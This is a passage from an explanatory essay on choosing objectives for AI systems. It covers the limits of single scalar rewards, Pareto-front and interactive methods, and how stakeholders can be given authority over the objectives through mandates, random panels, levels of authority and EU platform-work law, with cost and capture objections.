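Some harms depend on an even shorter period. Mertens and colleagues describe a workplace where three employees share three tasks that involve toxic substances. An employee's daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity, plus random variation, and harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled employee gets 17.5 a day from the most toxic task, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over 30 days. If the next most skilled employee takes a turn, they get 28 in one day, so sharing the work reduces monthly harm but increases daily harm. The researchers found that optimising for daily harm, monthly harm, long-run harm or all three together led to different schedules.

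A developer can unknowingly decide over what period, and for whom, a system should be fair by choosing where to average in a formula. Stakeholders who ask for fairness should therefore specify both the period and the people.

### When one reward can replace several

Standard training methods need a single reward, so developers have a strong incentive to build their chosen rule into one. Skalse and Abate prove that this is rarely possible. They study rules that rank all policies by their average scores, and they look for a reward that depends only on the current situation, s, and action, a, and gives the same ranking. Their theorem is that if any such reward exists, then a weighted sum of the original rewards will also do:

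R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

So a rule that ranks policies differently from every weighted sum has no equivalent reward.

In the van example, the town could give B a reward of 1 and the other two options 0, and the system would then choose B. But a coin toss between A and C earns the average of their two rewards, which can't be higher than both. The worst-goal-first rule, applied to averages, ranks the toss above both A and C, so no single reward can reproduce that ranking.

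Several corollaries cover the other rules:

- Strict priority has no equivalent reward if at least two of the goals really differ, meaning that neither is the same for every policy and they don't rank policies identically or in exactly opposite orders.
- Worst-goal-first has none unless one particular goal has the lowest score under every policy.
- Counting thresholds has none if some policies reach a threshold and others miss it.
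- Maximising one goal subject to a minimum on another has none, unless the two goals rank policies identically, every policy meets the minimum, or no policy exceeds it.

The exceptions are cases where the rule makes no real trade-off. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because training seldom finds the best policy. They note that their theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining different people's preferences.

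Avoiding risk is one of two other kinds of task that run into similar limits. Many people would choose a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The safe option then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that no second reward can produce this effect in general. If future rewards keep at least half their value from one step to the next, and two rewards order all conceivable histories the same way, their totals can differ only in their unit and zero point. A designer who knows a particular environment in detail can sometimes design a reward that avoids this problem, but it may fail in other environments.

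The other kind of task concerns what a system could have done, rather than what it did. Skalse and Abate give the example of a system that should always be able to return to where it started. A similar goal for a customer-service chatbot would be that users can always reach a human, whether or not they ask for one. For any one environment, a designer can list and penalise the situations that break the rule. But no single reward will express the task in every environment, unless the task mentions possibilities without actually depending on them.

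These results limit what a single reward can express, but they don't rule out optimisation. Researchers already have algorithms for strict priority, constraints, some attitudes to risk and some "could have done" tasks. Skalse and Abate also outline a way to train on any smooth function of the average scores. Stakeholders who want a worst-goal-first rule can reasonably ask for it, but the developer may need a less common training method.

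### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers also disagree about whether a single reward is the right foundation for AI in general. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, memory and planning to find and store nuts, and even a system that collects round pebbles might eventually have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion. The paper argues that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. It treats multi-objective learning as a special case, and argues that a solution to the general problem would cover all special cases, while solutions to special cases usually don't generalise.

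Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that having several rewards is the general case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They pointed out that weighted combinations can miss options on the Pareto front and that one number can't represent the strict priority of one goal over another. A system that learns about each goal separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, while a system trained only on the combined score has to learn again. They added that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, whose importance depends on the situation, even though evolution selects for reproduction alone.

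Vamplew and colleagues were also worried about safety. Silver and colleagues offered the pebble collector as a hopeful example of abilities growing from a simple goal, but Vamplew's group thought it resembled a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues were mainly concerned with how intelligence could arise, and Vamplew and colleagues agree that one reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation. It may be enough for many more, but that wouldn't make it a good way for people to state what they want from a system, because a capable system can pursue a badly chosen combination of goals as well as a good one.

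Silver and colleagues have a partial defence against the theorem on risk. In their framework the reward comes from an environment that can record everything that has happened, so it could give a reward equal to the square root of the total at the end. This would also work for a worst-goal-first rule applied to each case separately. It wouldn't work for a rule applied to averages across cases, because a coin toss between A and C can't have a higher expected reward than both of them, however much the environment records. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that some reasonable goals for groups of people need more than one number.

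### Fixing the weights beforehand

Most developers still choose weights before training. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this might work for a reservoir. An engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for electricity and a smaller penalty whenever farmers lack water. After training, the engineer checks the result and adjusts the weights until the system behaves acceptably.

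Hayes and colleagues make five objections. First, the engineer tries only a few combinations and stops at the first acceptable one, which may be far from the best. Second, the engineer makes decisions that belong to the government or to the people around the lake. Third, a single score explains little afterwards. If a household robot breaks a vase, its owner may learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then judge whether the robot misestimated the risk or gave it too much weight. Fourth, weights can't express every preference. Fifth, people change their minds, which means training the system again.

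Weights are also a poor guide to results. Doubling the reward for electricity doesn't double the amount of electricity. In the van example, raising the north's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves every patient from one district to the other, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 changes nothing.

Training a language model for several goals at once can improve some while making others worse. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems, with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They tested nine established methods of combining rewards and one of their own. In 19 of 30 runs they found interference, meaning that one goal fell well below its peak while another improved. Accuracy fell in all 19. One model reached 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when trained on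 a weighted sum of all three goals. In a separate test on summarising, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4 and left out most of the content.

Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a formula for the effect of one small training step:

change in a goal's score ≈ step size × covariance(goal's score, combined score)

The covariance is positive when answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on that goal. If it is negative, training makes the goal worse even as the combined score rises. But the covariance was almost never negative in the mathematics and summarising tests, so the formula doesn't explain the worst declines. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 involved two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, most methods improved all three goals.

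The researchers' own method raises a goal's weight when its covariance gets too low. At the strongest setting they tested, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The method didn't stop the summaries from collapsing. It also raised accuracy's share of the total weight to 74%. If stakeholders had agreed to weight the three goals equally, the developer would have had to depart from those weights to get closer to what the stakeholders probably wanted.

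Fixing weights in advance requires only one training run, and it suits goals with an accepted exchange rate, such as two costs in the same currency. When goals have no such rate, agreeing on weights doesn't mean agreeing on a result. A group would do better to specify what results it would accept and check whether the trained system delivers them.

### Computing the options first

Designers can compute many policies on the Pareto front, show people what each achieves and let them choose, instead of fixing the weights on each goal first. American officials did this with a dashboard for lung transplants. People who live by a reservoir could compare an extra flood every fifty years with a certain amount of water for farms, which is much easier to discuss than weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

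Vamplew and colleagues describe a review cycle in which the system learns a set of policies, people or an automatic rule select one, and an overseer examines the results. If priorities change, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining. If the estimates of the results were wrong, the system needs more training. If people discover a new goal, the developer has to change the system itself.

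The simplest way to compute a front is to train a system repeatedly with different weights, but this misses options like B. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much it misses in a game where a submarine searches for treasure. More valuable treasure lies further away and every move has a cost, so there are ten optimal trade-offs between value and time. The researchers compared the weighted sum with two other methods. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point, z, which has the best score on every goal, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

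max(w₁|z₁ − v₁|, w₂|z₂ − v₂|)

For the van, the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, this rule selects B, whose largest shortfall is 6 patients, compared with 10 for the other options. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, keeps sets of vectors during training and doesn't need weights.

| Method | Optimal trade-offs found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 11 sets of weights | 2 |
| Chebyshev, 11 sets of weights | 3 |
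| Pareto Q-learning | 9 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, a small treasure close by and a large one far away. Chebyshev scalarisation did little better, although in principle it can reach the middle of the front. Both methods found other solutions during training but did not retain them, so the learning algorithm probably caused some of the failures.

In a second game with three goals, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev. With 64 sets of weights, it found 12 solutions and Chebyshev found 9 according to the paper's table, or 14 and 11 according to its text. Nobody knows the true front for this game, which has too many possible situations for Pareto Q-learning to handle. The weighted sum's failure in the first game was therefore due to the shape of that game's front, and doesn't show that the method always performs badly.

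A front also becomes harder to compute and display as the number of goals grows. Hayes and colleagues mention a study that lists 17 objectives for buying a military tank. Trying every set of weights in steps of 0.1 would take more than five million runs and produce more results than anyone could take in. Stakeholders may need to turn some goals into constraints first, so that only a few remain to trade off.

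Even a complete front can leave out important differences between policies. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) changed the submarine game by putting treasure on both sides of the starting point. Two neighboring policies on the front could then have almost the same scores while one went left and the other went right. If the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country, a user could not tell from the scores which policy would enter them.

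To find such cases automatically, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy and use a neural network to map the policies so that those with similar behaviour lie close together. They then look for pairs that have similar scores but are far apart on the map. One measure of how well closeness in score agrees with closeness on the map equals 1 when the two match. It was about 0.5 in the left–right game and 0.99 in a version with treasure on one side only.

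Mone and colleagues also tested 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot. Overall agreement was high, at 0.945, but the method still picked out pairs that differed visibly. One policy threw the robot's body forward with large movements, while its neighbour on the front kept the robot upright and moved smoothly. For a simulated running robot, people could hardly see the differences within the pairs it picked out. They stress that people still have to judge whether a difference matters. Stakeholders who choose from a front should therefore watch the policies run or read examples of their decisions. If they care about a difference that the scores don't show, a goal is probably missing.

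### Asking people along the way

Interactive methods repeatedly show people a few options, use their choices to estimate which trade-offs they might like, and focus the search on those trade-offs. This avoids computing the whole Pareto front, and people can respond to concrete behaviour before they have worked out their priorities.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several people who want different things and can't write down a reward. The system first explores to collect varied behaviour. It then shows pairs of short clips to several "teachers", who choose the one they prefer, and fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices. Next, it trains six policies that each weight the teachers differently. The system repeats the asking and training, and at the end each stakeholder can pick one of the six policies.

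The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, using programs with conflicting goals as the teachers. In a moon-landing game, for instance, one teacher wanted precise landings and the other wanted to save fuel. Two simpler approaches, averaging the learned rewards and pooling all the teachers' choices into one reward model, made almost no progress. The new method performed closest to a version that knew the teachers' true rewards.

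However, the new method had an advantage in the comparison with the simpler approaches. Adikari and colleagues scored each teacher by whichever policy suited that teacher best, so the new method had six chances and the simpler approaches had one. This is fair if everyone can have their own policy, but not if everyone must share one, as when a town with one van has to choose a single schedule. Against a rival method that also trained six policies, the new method covered clearly more of the possible trade-offs on one task and about the same on the other three.

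There is little evidence yet from real people. The only human teachers were the researchers, who each made 200 choices in under half an hour and produced a policy that balanced fast and calm movement. The method also normally combines teachers' preferences in a weighted sum. If residents chose B over both A and C, no weights would match their answers, and the search might treat a sincere wish for compromise as a mistake. Interactive systems should therefore offer compromises that a weighted sum would never produce, and let people confirm the final choice.

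### What people still have to measure and decide

None of these methods can account for a goal that nobody measures. If the clinic that left home visits out of its objective computed a Pareto front for its other two services, every option on the front would still give home visits no time.

The front shows the trade-offs between the goals that people do measure and gives them specific options to choose from. The town can see that serving both districts every day means treating two fewer patients in total. Its residents still have to decide whether equal service is worth treating fewer patients, and if the north wants A and the south wants C, they also need to agree on who makes the final decision.

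## Settling who takes part, what they decide and with what authority

Residents would do better to agree on who should decide before anyone says what they want. Once the north and south of the town both want the van, they will struggle to agree, because each side can guess which decision-maker would favour it. They need a mandate, a short document that states which decisions are open, who will make them and what the owner must do with the outcome. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes a democratic process that starts from a remit, which sets the scope of the decision, and a constituent population, whom the participants must represent.

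### The decisions that people could make

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify eight points in the development of a machine learning system where stakeholders have preferences that a developer could act on. The table applies them to a company that ranks job applicants and gives a rough judgement of how much help lay people would need.

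| Decision | Example | Can lay people decide unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Should software help choose interviewees at all? | Yes, once they know what it would do and to whom |
| Data | May the system use applicants' social media posts? | Mostly, though an expert should explain what leaving data out would cost |
| Labels | Is a "good applicant" someone who gets hired or someone who performs well? | Yes, if they know which records exist |
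| Model architecture | What kind of model should the developer use? | No, but they can require that the company be able to explain each rejection |
| Objective and metrics | How much should a representative list count against the hiring rate? | They can set priorities but not write the formula |
| Fine-tuning | What principles should a chatbot follow when it answers applicants? | Yes |
| Deployment | Has the finished system met the agreed limits? | Only with an independent tester |
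| Behaviour in use | Which outside sources may the system consult about an applicant? | Yes for general rules, but not case by case |

The owners of a system often decide whether to use it without involving stakeholders. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners who had published on participatory AI. Several in the public sector said that legislation already required risk assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss how an agency used them but not whether it should.

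The choice can also be conditional. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders set conditions before development begins, such as a maximum level of bias, and that the owner may deploy the system only if it meets them. People may still disagree about whether a test shows that the system meets a condition. For example, the group might allow a gap of 3 percentage points between men's and women's interview rates, and a trial might find a gap of 2.5 points with a margin of error of 1 point. The mandate should name who decides whether the system passes.

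Bachmann and colleagues also want separate permission for each use, because companies often repurpose systems. Patients who accept software that finds people in need of extra care haven't agreed to let an insurer set premiums with it. They would also go beyond European data protection law, which lets people decide about their own records, by having those affected decide together which kinds of data a system may use. This would partly address Kasy's worry about the insurer that learns from volunteers and then turns other people away.

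Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are good at stating values and acceptable levels of risk, and at judging afterwards whether an institution kept to them. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or choosing an emergency response, which require speed and specialist knowledge, but they can set limits on the response in advance. For example, if an applicant ranker suddenly rejects everyone from one university, engineers should find the cause, but an assembly could already have decided that recruiters must read the applications in the meantime.

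### Choosing the participants

The owner of a project usually decides who counts as a stakeholder. Delgado and colleagues found in interviews that project owners often chose the participants, assigned their roles and decided whether they had to reach agreement. A mandate should take these choices away from the owner, or at least make them public. Bachmann and colleagues go further and don't count the company that controls a system as a stakeholder, since it already has the final say over what the system does.

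One alternative is random selection, or sortition, which many countries use for juries. According to *Frequently asked questions*, an online guide to deliberative democracy, organisers select anywhere from tens to thousands of people, giving everyone a roughly equal chance of being chosen. Because the group is small, they can often afford to pay its members, who may each spend more than 40 hours on the question. The guide adds that a lottery removes many of the bad incentives of electoral politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* reports that supporters also argue that a large and varied enough random group pools knowledge from across society while avoiding much of the usual polarisation.

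A lottery can easily miss a small group, however. If a group makes up a share p of the population and the panel has n members, the chance that the panel contains nobody from the group is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a disability affects 2% of people, a lottery has a 36% chance of selecting no one with it for a panel of 50, and a 13% chance for a panel of 100. Even if the panel of 100 includes the expected two members with the disability, the other 98 can outvote them on a matter that may hardly affect anyone else.

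Random selection also needs a list to draw from. A delivery platform has a list of its couriers and an employer has one of its applicants, but each controls its own list. The hospital's records would have included the patients whom the software passed over, but not people who never reached a hospital. No list of stakeholders exists for a language model that people use or encounter all over the world.

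Elected or organised representatives, such as unions and patients' associations, can build up expertise and stay involved for years. Bachmann and colleagues think they could stand in for the public on technical questions. A random panel usually disbands after its last meeting, so someone else has to check whether the owner ignores it. But an organisation represents its members first. The Nordic graphic workers' project, for example, served its own trade well but left out the typists.

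Open calls, in which anyone may respond, cost little to run and can turn up problems that the organisers hadn't thought of. They favour people with free time and strong views, and a company or campaign can easily flood them. They seem more useful for collecting concerns than for making decisions.

Finally, a process can give more weight to the people most affected. Participatory design has often worked this way. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) note in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that it often deliberately involves marginalised people and doesn't try to include every possible stakeholder. Unequal weights conflict with anonymity, a standard condition in voting theory that requires a rule to ignore who cast each vote. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is the right condition here, because some people have much more at stake. They also point out that a system can satisfy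 anonymity by ignoring everyone's input.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers should set the weights. But somebody then has to choose the council, which raises the same problem again. A lottery is probably the best way to choose it, since nobody can know in advance whom a lottery will favour. Many systems could sensibly use a random panel with some seats reserved for the most affected groups, and a union or association with the standing to check what happens afterwards. For people with the disability in the example, reserving 10 of 100 seats would guarantee a real presence without giving them control.

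### Advice and authority

Participants also need to know what will happen to their answer. Ovadya and colleagues define six levels of authority, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The levels of authority run from an owner who decides alone to an owner who has given up control of a whole area of decisions. For the applicant ranker, they might look like this.

| Level | What happens |
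|---|---|
| L0, unilateral | The company writes the objective itself |
| L1, informing | A panel recommends a more representative list of interviewees, and the company decides what to make of that |
| L2, specifying | The panel writes a usable objective and limits, which the company must adopt unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3, binding | The company adopts the panel's decision as written, unless a procedure fixed beforehand finds it infeasible |
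| L4, initiating | A new binding panel meets automatically whenever the company plans to replace the system |
| L5, governing the process | Panels and other bodies decide when and how future panels meet |

L1 is consultation, and L3 and above are binding participation. L2 could be close to either, depending on when the company may veto a decision. If it may do so for any business reason, the panel has little more power than an adviser, but if it may veto only illegal decisions, the panel's decisions are nearly binding.

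One organisation can work at several levels. The Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on Meta's social networks. Ovadya and colleagues place its binding decisions on individual posts at L4 and its advisory opinions on Meta's general policies at L1. They add that the board was not designed to represent the public. For someone who wants to change a system's objectives, the general policies matter more than any single post. Ovadya and colleagues also place AI companies' public consultations on the behaviour of language models at L1.

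The levels measure a panel's power over the question it is given. A company could reach L3 by holding a binding vote on the wording of its rejection emails while still deciding the objective alone. A claim to a high level therefore means little without a list of the decisions it covers.

Giving participants more authority isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits the owner to a poor decision. They see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it harms or benefits outsiders, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. An applicant ranker meets all three conditions, at least at a large employer. A bad objective harms applicants, who can avoid it only by not applying. A system that suggests songs probably doesn't meet the conditions.

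An owner who is nervous about a binding process can limit it, for example to two years. The owner also needs a way to make the commitment binding. A manager's public promise to follow a panel's decision may not survive a change of manager, whereas a contract or a clause in the company's rules might. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask separately whether an organisation has committed to the outcome and whether it has the legal and technical means to make that commitment binding.

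Kasy wants binding participation and suggests two institutions. In the first, a random and representative group of stakeholders meets regularly, learns about the issue, debates it and decides. In the second, liquid democracy, everyone may vote on important questions or pass their vote to anybody they trust, who may pass it on. A courier without time to study a platform's pay formula could delegate that vote to a colleague and still vote directly on safety.

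Liquid democracy gives every stakeholder a say, but it can concentrate power. If 400 of 1,000 couriers delegate their votes, directly or through friends, to the same organiser, that person controls two-fifths of the votes. The couriers may want this, but it also gives the platform one obvious person to win over. The regular panel seems better suited to choosing an objective, because its members have time to see what each option would do. All stakeholders could then vote to accept or reject the panel's choice, which would give those not on the panel some control over it.

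### What projects have done so far

Delgado and colleagues analysed interviews and 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI. Most projects consulted people about particular details but didn't let them make the key design decisions. Many used stand-ins for the people affected. In one project on educational software, teachers imagined themselves as children. In another project, a participant trained a model of their preferences, which would then vote in their place on how to allocate resources. It would keep doing so for an unspecified time, even if the participant changed their mind.

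Critics have questioned what participation is for. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels images for a company takes part in building its system but gains no say over what it is for. Birhane, Díaz and colleagues (2022) separate projects that aim to improve an algorithm's performance from those that aim to improve the process or to explore a problem together, and complain that nobody has made clear what meaningful participation involves. Writing a mandate won't settle that argument, but people can at least learn from it which kind of participation they are joining.

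These criticisms come from interviews and papers that are now several years old. More recent work describes some larger and longer projects, but participants still have to work within limits that developers set. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examined the "brokers" who connect participants with developers, and found that brokers struggle to fit people into established engineering routines. For instance, a patient may want to explain why a question is the wrong one to ask, but the dataset can only record an answer. The more successful projects taught people about the system and had a way of handling their frustration and dissent.

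Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations in Montréal helped to build a dataset for a model that generates images of public spaces. The dataset contains 37,710 comparisons between images on six criteria, which the project distilled from 634 concepts that the communities had defined. When residents later compared the retrained model with the original, 700 judgements favoured the retrained one, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Participation seems to have improved the model where people had a preference, but in more than half of the judgements they had none. Mushkani thinks a city should discuss these neutral judgements rather than force them into a score.

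Projects like this depend on knowledge of a particular place, which is hard to combine with a system that works the same way everywhere. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) examines this tension. Writing separately for Tech Policy Press, Meg Young observes that companies and governments both tend to centralise decisions and deploy one system at scale, but she thinks affected communities can still direct development towards the problems they see. Mushkani's work shows one way to combine local knowledge with scale within a city. Small groups of residents, 12 in one study and 28 in another, judged images of streets, and a model trained on labels produced with residents scored about 45,000 more. Because the model applies a few people's judgements to so many images, any gap in who took part affects scores across the whole map.

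Deliberation in general has long been hard to scale. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) concludes that, despite decades of work on design, most experiments have stayed small and rarely led institutions to respond. Better methods alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, and people may need a right to take part that doesn't depend on the owner's goodwill.

### Legal rights to be consulted

Workers have the clearest rights of this kind. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers about 43 million people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) explains that platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate their performance and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The Brussels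 Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can ask a person to review significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions.

Consulting workers before a change could catch flaws before they do harm. In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers. Those who missed work lost access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. Couriers' representatives would probably have spotted this flaw as soon as someone described the rule to them, but the court could only deal with it after couriers had lost work.

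The directive fits awkwardly into Ovadya and colleagues' levels. The law sets when consultation must happen, which they associate with L4, but the platform needn't follow the advice, which is L1. The requirement is still worth having, because a platform that must consult before each change has to explain what it plans to do. If consultation were voluntary, the owner could avoid the subject altogether.

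The directive takes effect through national laws, and most countries are late. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and it fined Germany €34 million over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. The final laws may also disappoint. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

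Some employees already have stronger rights. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before it introduces technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. This is binding participation, though it covers the use of monitoring technology and not every objective a company might choose. Self-employed people generally don't elect works councils, so it matters that the directive presumes app workers to be employees when a platform controls their work.

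All of these rights belong to people who already work for the organisation. Rejected job applicants and patients passed over by a hospital's software don't elect the works council. Giving them a comparable say would need new law or a voluntary commitment by the owner.

### Cost

The most practical objection to participatory design is that it takes too much time and money. One person whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed called full participation absurd, because participants who joined in every decision would have no life of their own. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask people about only a few important decisions.

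A rough calculation gives an idea of the price. Suppose that a panel has 100 members who each spend 40 hours on the task, and that the organiser pays them $30 an hour. Their pay comes to

100 × 40 × $30 = $120,000

If facilitators, experts, travel and rooms cost twice as much again, the total is $360,000. A panel that makes six decisions would cost $60,000 per decision. The hours are realistic for an intensive process, but the hourly rate and the other costs are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

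Whether that is expensive depends mainly on how many people the system affects. The company that Li and colleagues studied received about 26,600 applications a year. If the panel's decisions stood for two years, the panel would cost about $7 per application. The same panel would cost a firm with 500 applications a year $360 per application, which few such firms would pay. Small organisations would have to share a panel, perhaps one for a whole industry, or use a smaller one. On the same assumptions, a panel of 24 would cost about $86,000 but would have a 62% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

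Scale makes local knowledge harder to use, but it also makes consulting people easier to afford, so the owners of the largest systems have the weakest case for saying they can't afford it.

Paying for meetings may also be the smaller part of the effort. If each of the 37,710 comparisons in the Montréal dataset took 30 seconds, they would take about 314 hours in total, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The project took two years, presumably because most of the time went into finding partners, agreeing on criteria and building trust. Organisers who budget only for the hours people spend answering questions will probably run out of time and money.

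Ovadya and colleagues argue that participation in some critical decisions would be much cheaper for companies than reacting to regulation, being broken up under competition law or losing the public's trust, but they give no figures. The penalties can be large. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. It is hard to say, though, how often consultation would have prevented a fine, so this argument will appeal most to companies that already expect trouble.

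### Technical difficulty

A second objection is that the subject is too technical. Kasy replies that people can judge an objective without understanding the methods. This seems right for choices such as whether to predict a patient's costs or their health.

Kasy's reply is weaker on the consequences of an objective. In the van example, a small change in the weights moved every patient from one district to the other, and nobody could guess that from the weights alone. Participants need someone to work out what each option would do, and that person shouldn't answer only to the owner. A panel with its own technical adviser could ask for options that the developer hadn't offered.

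Bachmann and colleagues note that developers can also easily dismiss public opinion by appealing to feasibility, because a model's architecture does have to suit the task. They suggest two ways to divide the work. The developer could remove the models that aren't capable enough and let stakeholders choose among the rest, or stakeholders could rule out models they find unacceptable, such as ones that use too much energy, and leave the final choice to the developer.

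The same danger exists at L3, where the owner must follow a decision unless it is infeasible. If the developer alone judges feasibility, this exception could make the rule ineffective. The mandate should give that judgement to an independent engineer and require written reasons.

### Capture

The third objection is that someone will take over the process. The owner has the most opportunities to do this, because it can choose the question, the participants and the information they see, and then interpret what they decided. Delgado and colleagues' review cites earlier critics who call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select from options that others have defined. Outside groups can also take over by filling an open call with supporters or by winning over people who hold many delegated votes.

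Choosing the panel by lottery makes it hard to know whom to lobby before the members are selected, but it doesn't prevent a biased question. Letting the panel call its own witnesses and rewrite the options would help with that. Ovadya and colleagues also recommend outside watchdogs with enough power to hold an owner to its promises. They point out that a process must also survive false accusations of manipulation, which is another reason to publish how the organisers chose people and what the panel saw.

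Stakeholders also need protection from having their answers used against them. Bachmann and colleagues borrow from voting theory the condition that taking part should never leave someone worse off than staying away. They warn that a system might exploit people's stated preferences to pursue its main objective at their expense. For example, couriers might tell a platform the lowest pay they would accept so that it could set a fair minimum, and the platform might then offer each courier only that amount. The mandate should therefore limit what the owner may do with people's answers.

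AI tools could reduce the cost of large discussions by summarising arguments and looking for common ground. They would also give whoever runs them another way to influence the result. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such tools well. Until that changes, a company whose system is under discussion shouldn't supply the model that summarises what people said about it.

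No process will be free of influence, but a panel that the owner influences somewhat may still be better than the usual alternative, which is letting the owner choose the objective alone. This does not hold if the panel has no real power and mainly makes the owner's choice look legitimate. People who suspect this can reasonably refuse to take part.

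## Drawing out what people want the system to pursue

The people a mandate names as decision-makers still have to tell the developer what they want. Few of them could write it as a formula, and a broad question such as "How much does fairness matter to you?" produces answers that nobody can use to train a system. Elicitation methods therefore use narrower questions, which may have participants compare individual cases, the goals themselves or the results of a whole system. The same person can give different answers depending on which of these they compare.

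### Choosing between two cases

The usual method is to show participants two cases and ask them to pick one. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, described two fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Participants saw four or five facts about each patient, such as how many years of life a transplant would add and how many people depended on the patient.

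A computer then looks for weights that reproduce the choices. It can use the Bradley–Terry model, as developers do with ratings of chatbot answers, but with a weighted sum of the facts as each patient's score:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ and B₁ are the values of the first fact for patients A and B, and β₁ is its weight. Suppose someone's choices imply a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each dependent child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two. A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8, so the model gives a 55% chance that this person picks A.

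The method suits decisions that come up often and depend on a few facts. Participants don't need to have any weights in mind, and most people find it easier to choose between two patients than to put a number on a year of life. But a choice doesn't include the reasons for it, which *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) describes as a general weakness of training on preferences. A weighted sum may also be the wrong model of how someone decides, for example if they consider a patient's criminal record only to break ties.

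The organiser also chooses which facts participants see about each option. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) warns that if these descriptions represent the options badly, the results can't reflect what participants think. Participants also usually can't reject both options. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, discuss software that assigns pupils to schools, and argue that satisfying individual preferences for scarce places may hold back social justice. A parent who wants the local school to be better can't express that by ranking the schools on offer.

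### Setting the weights directly

Participants can instead score each goal on a list, for example by dividing 100 points among the goals. The computer only has to add up the scores. This method suits people who already hold firm principles, and it lets them write exceptions, such as ignoring an organisation's size or giving extra points only above a certain level of poverty.

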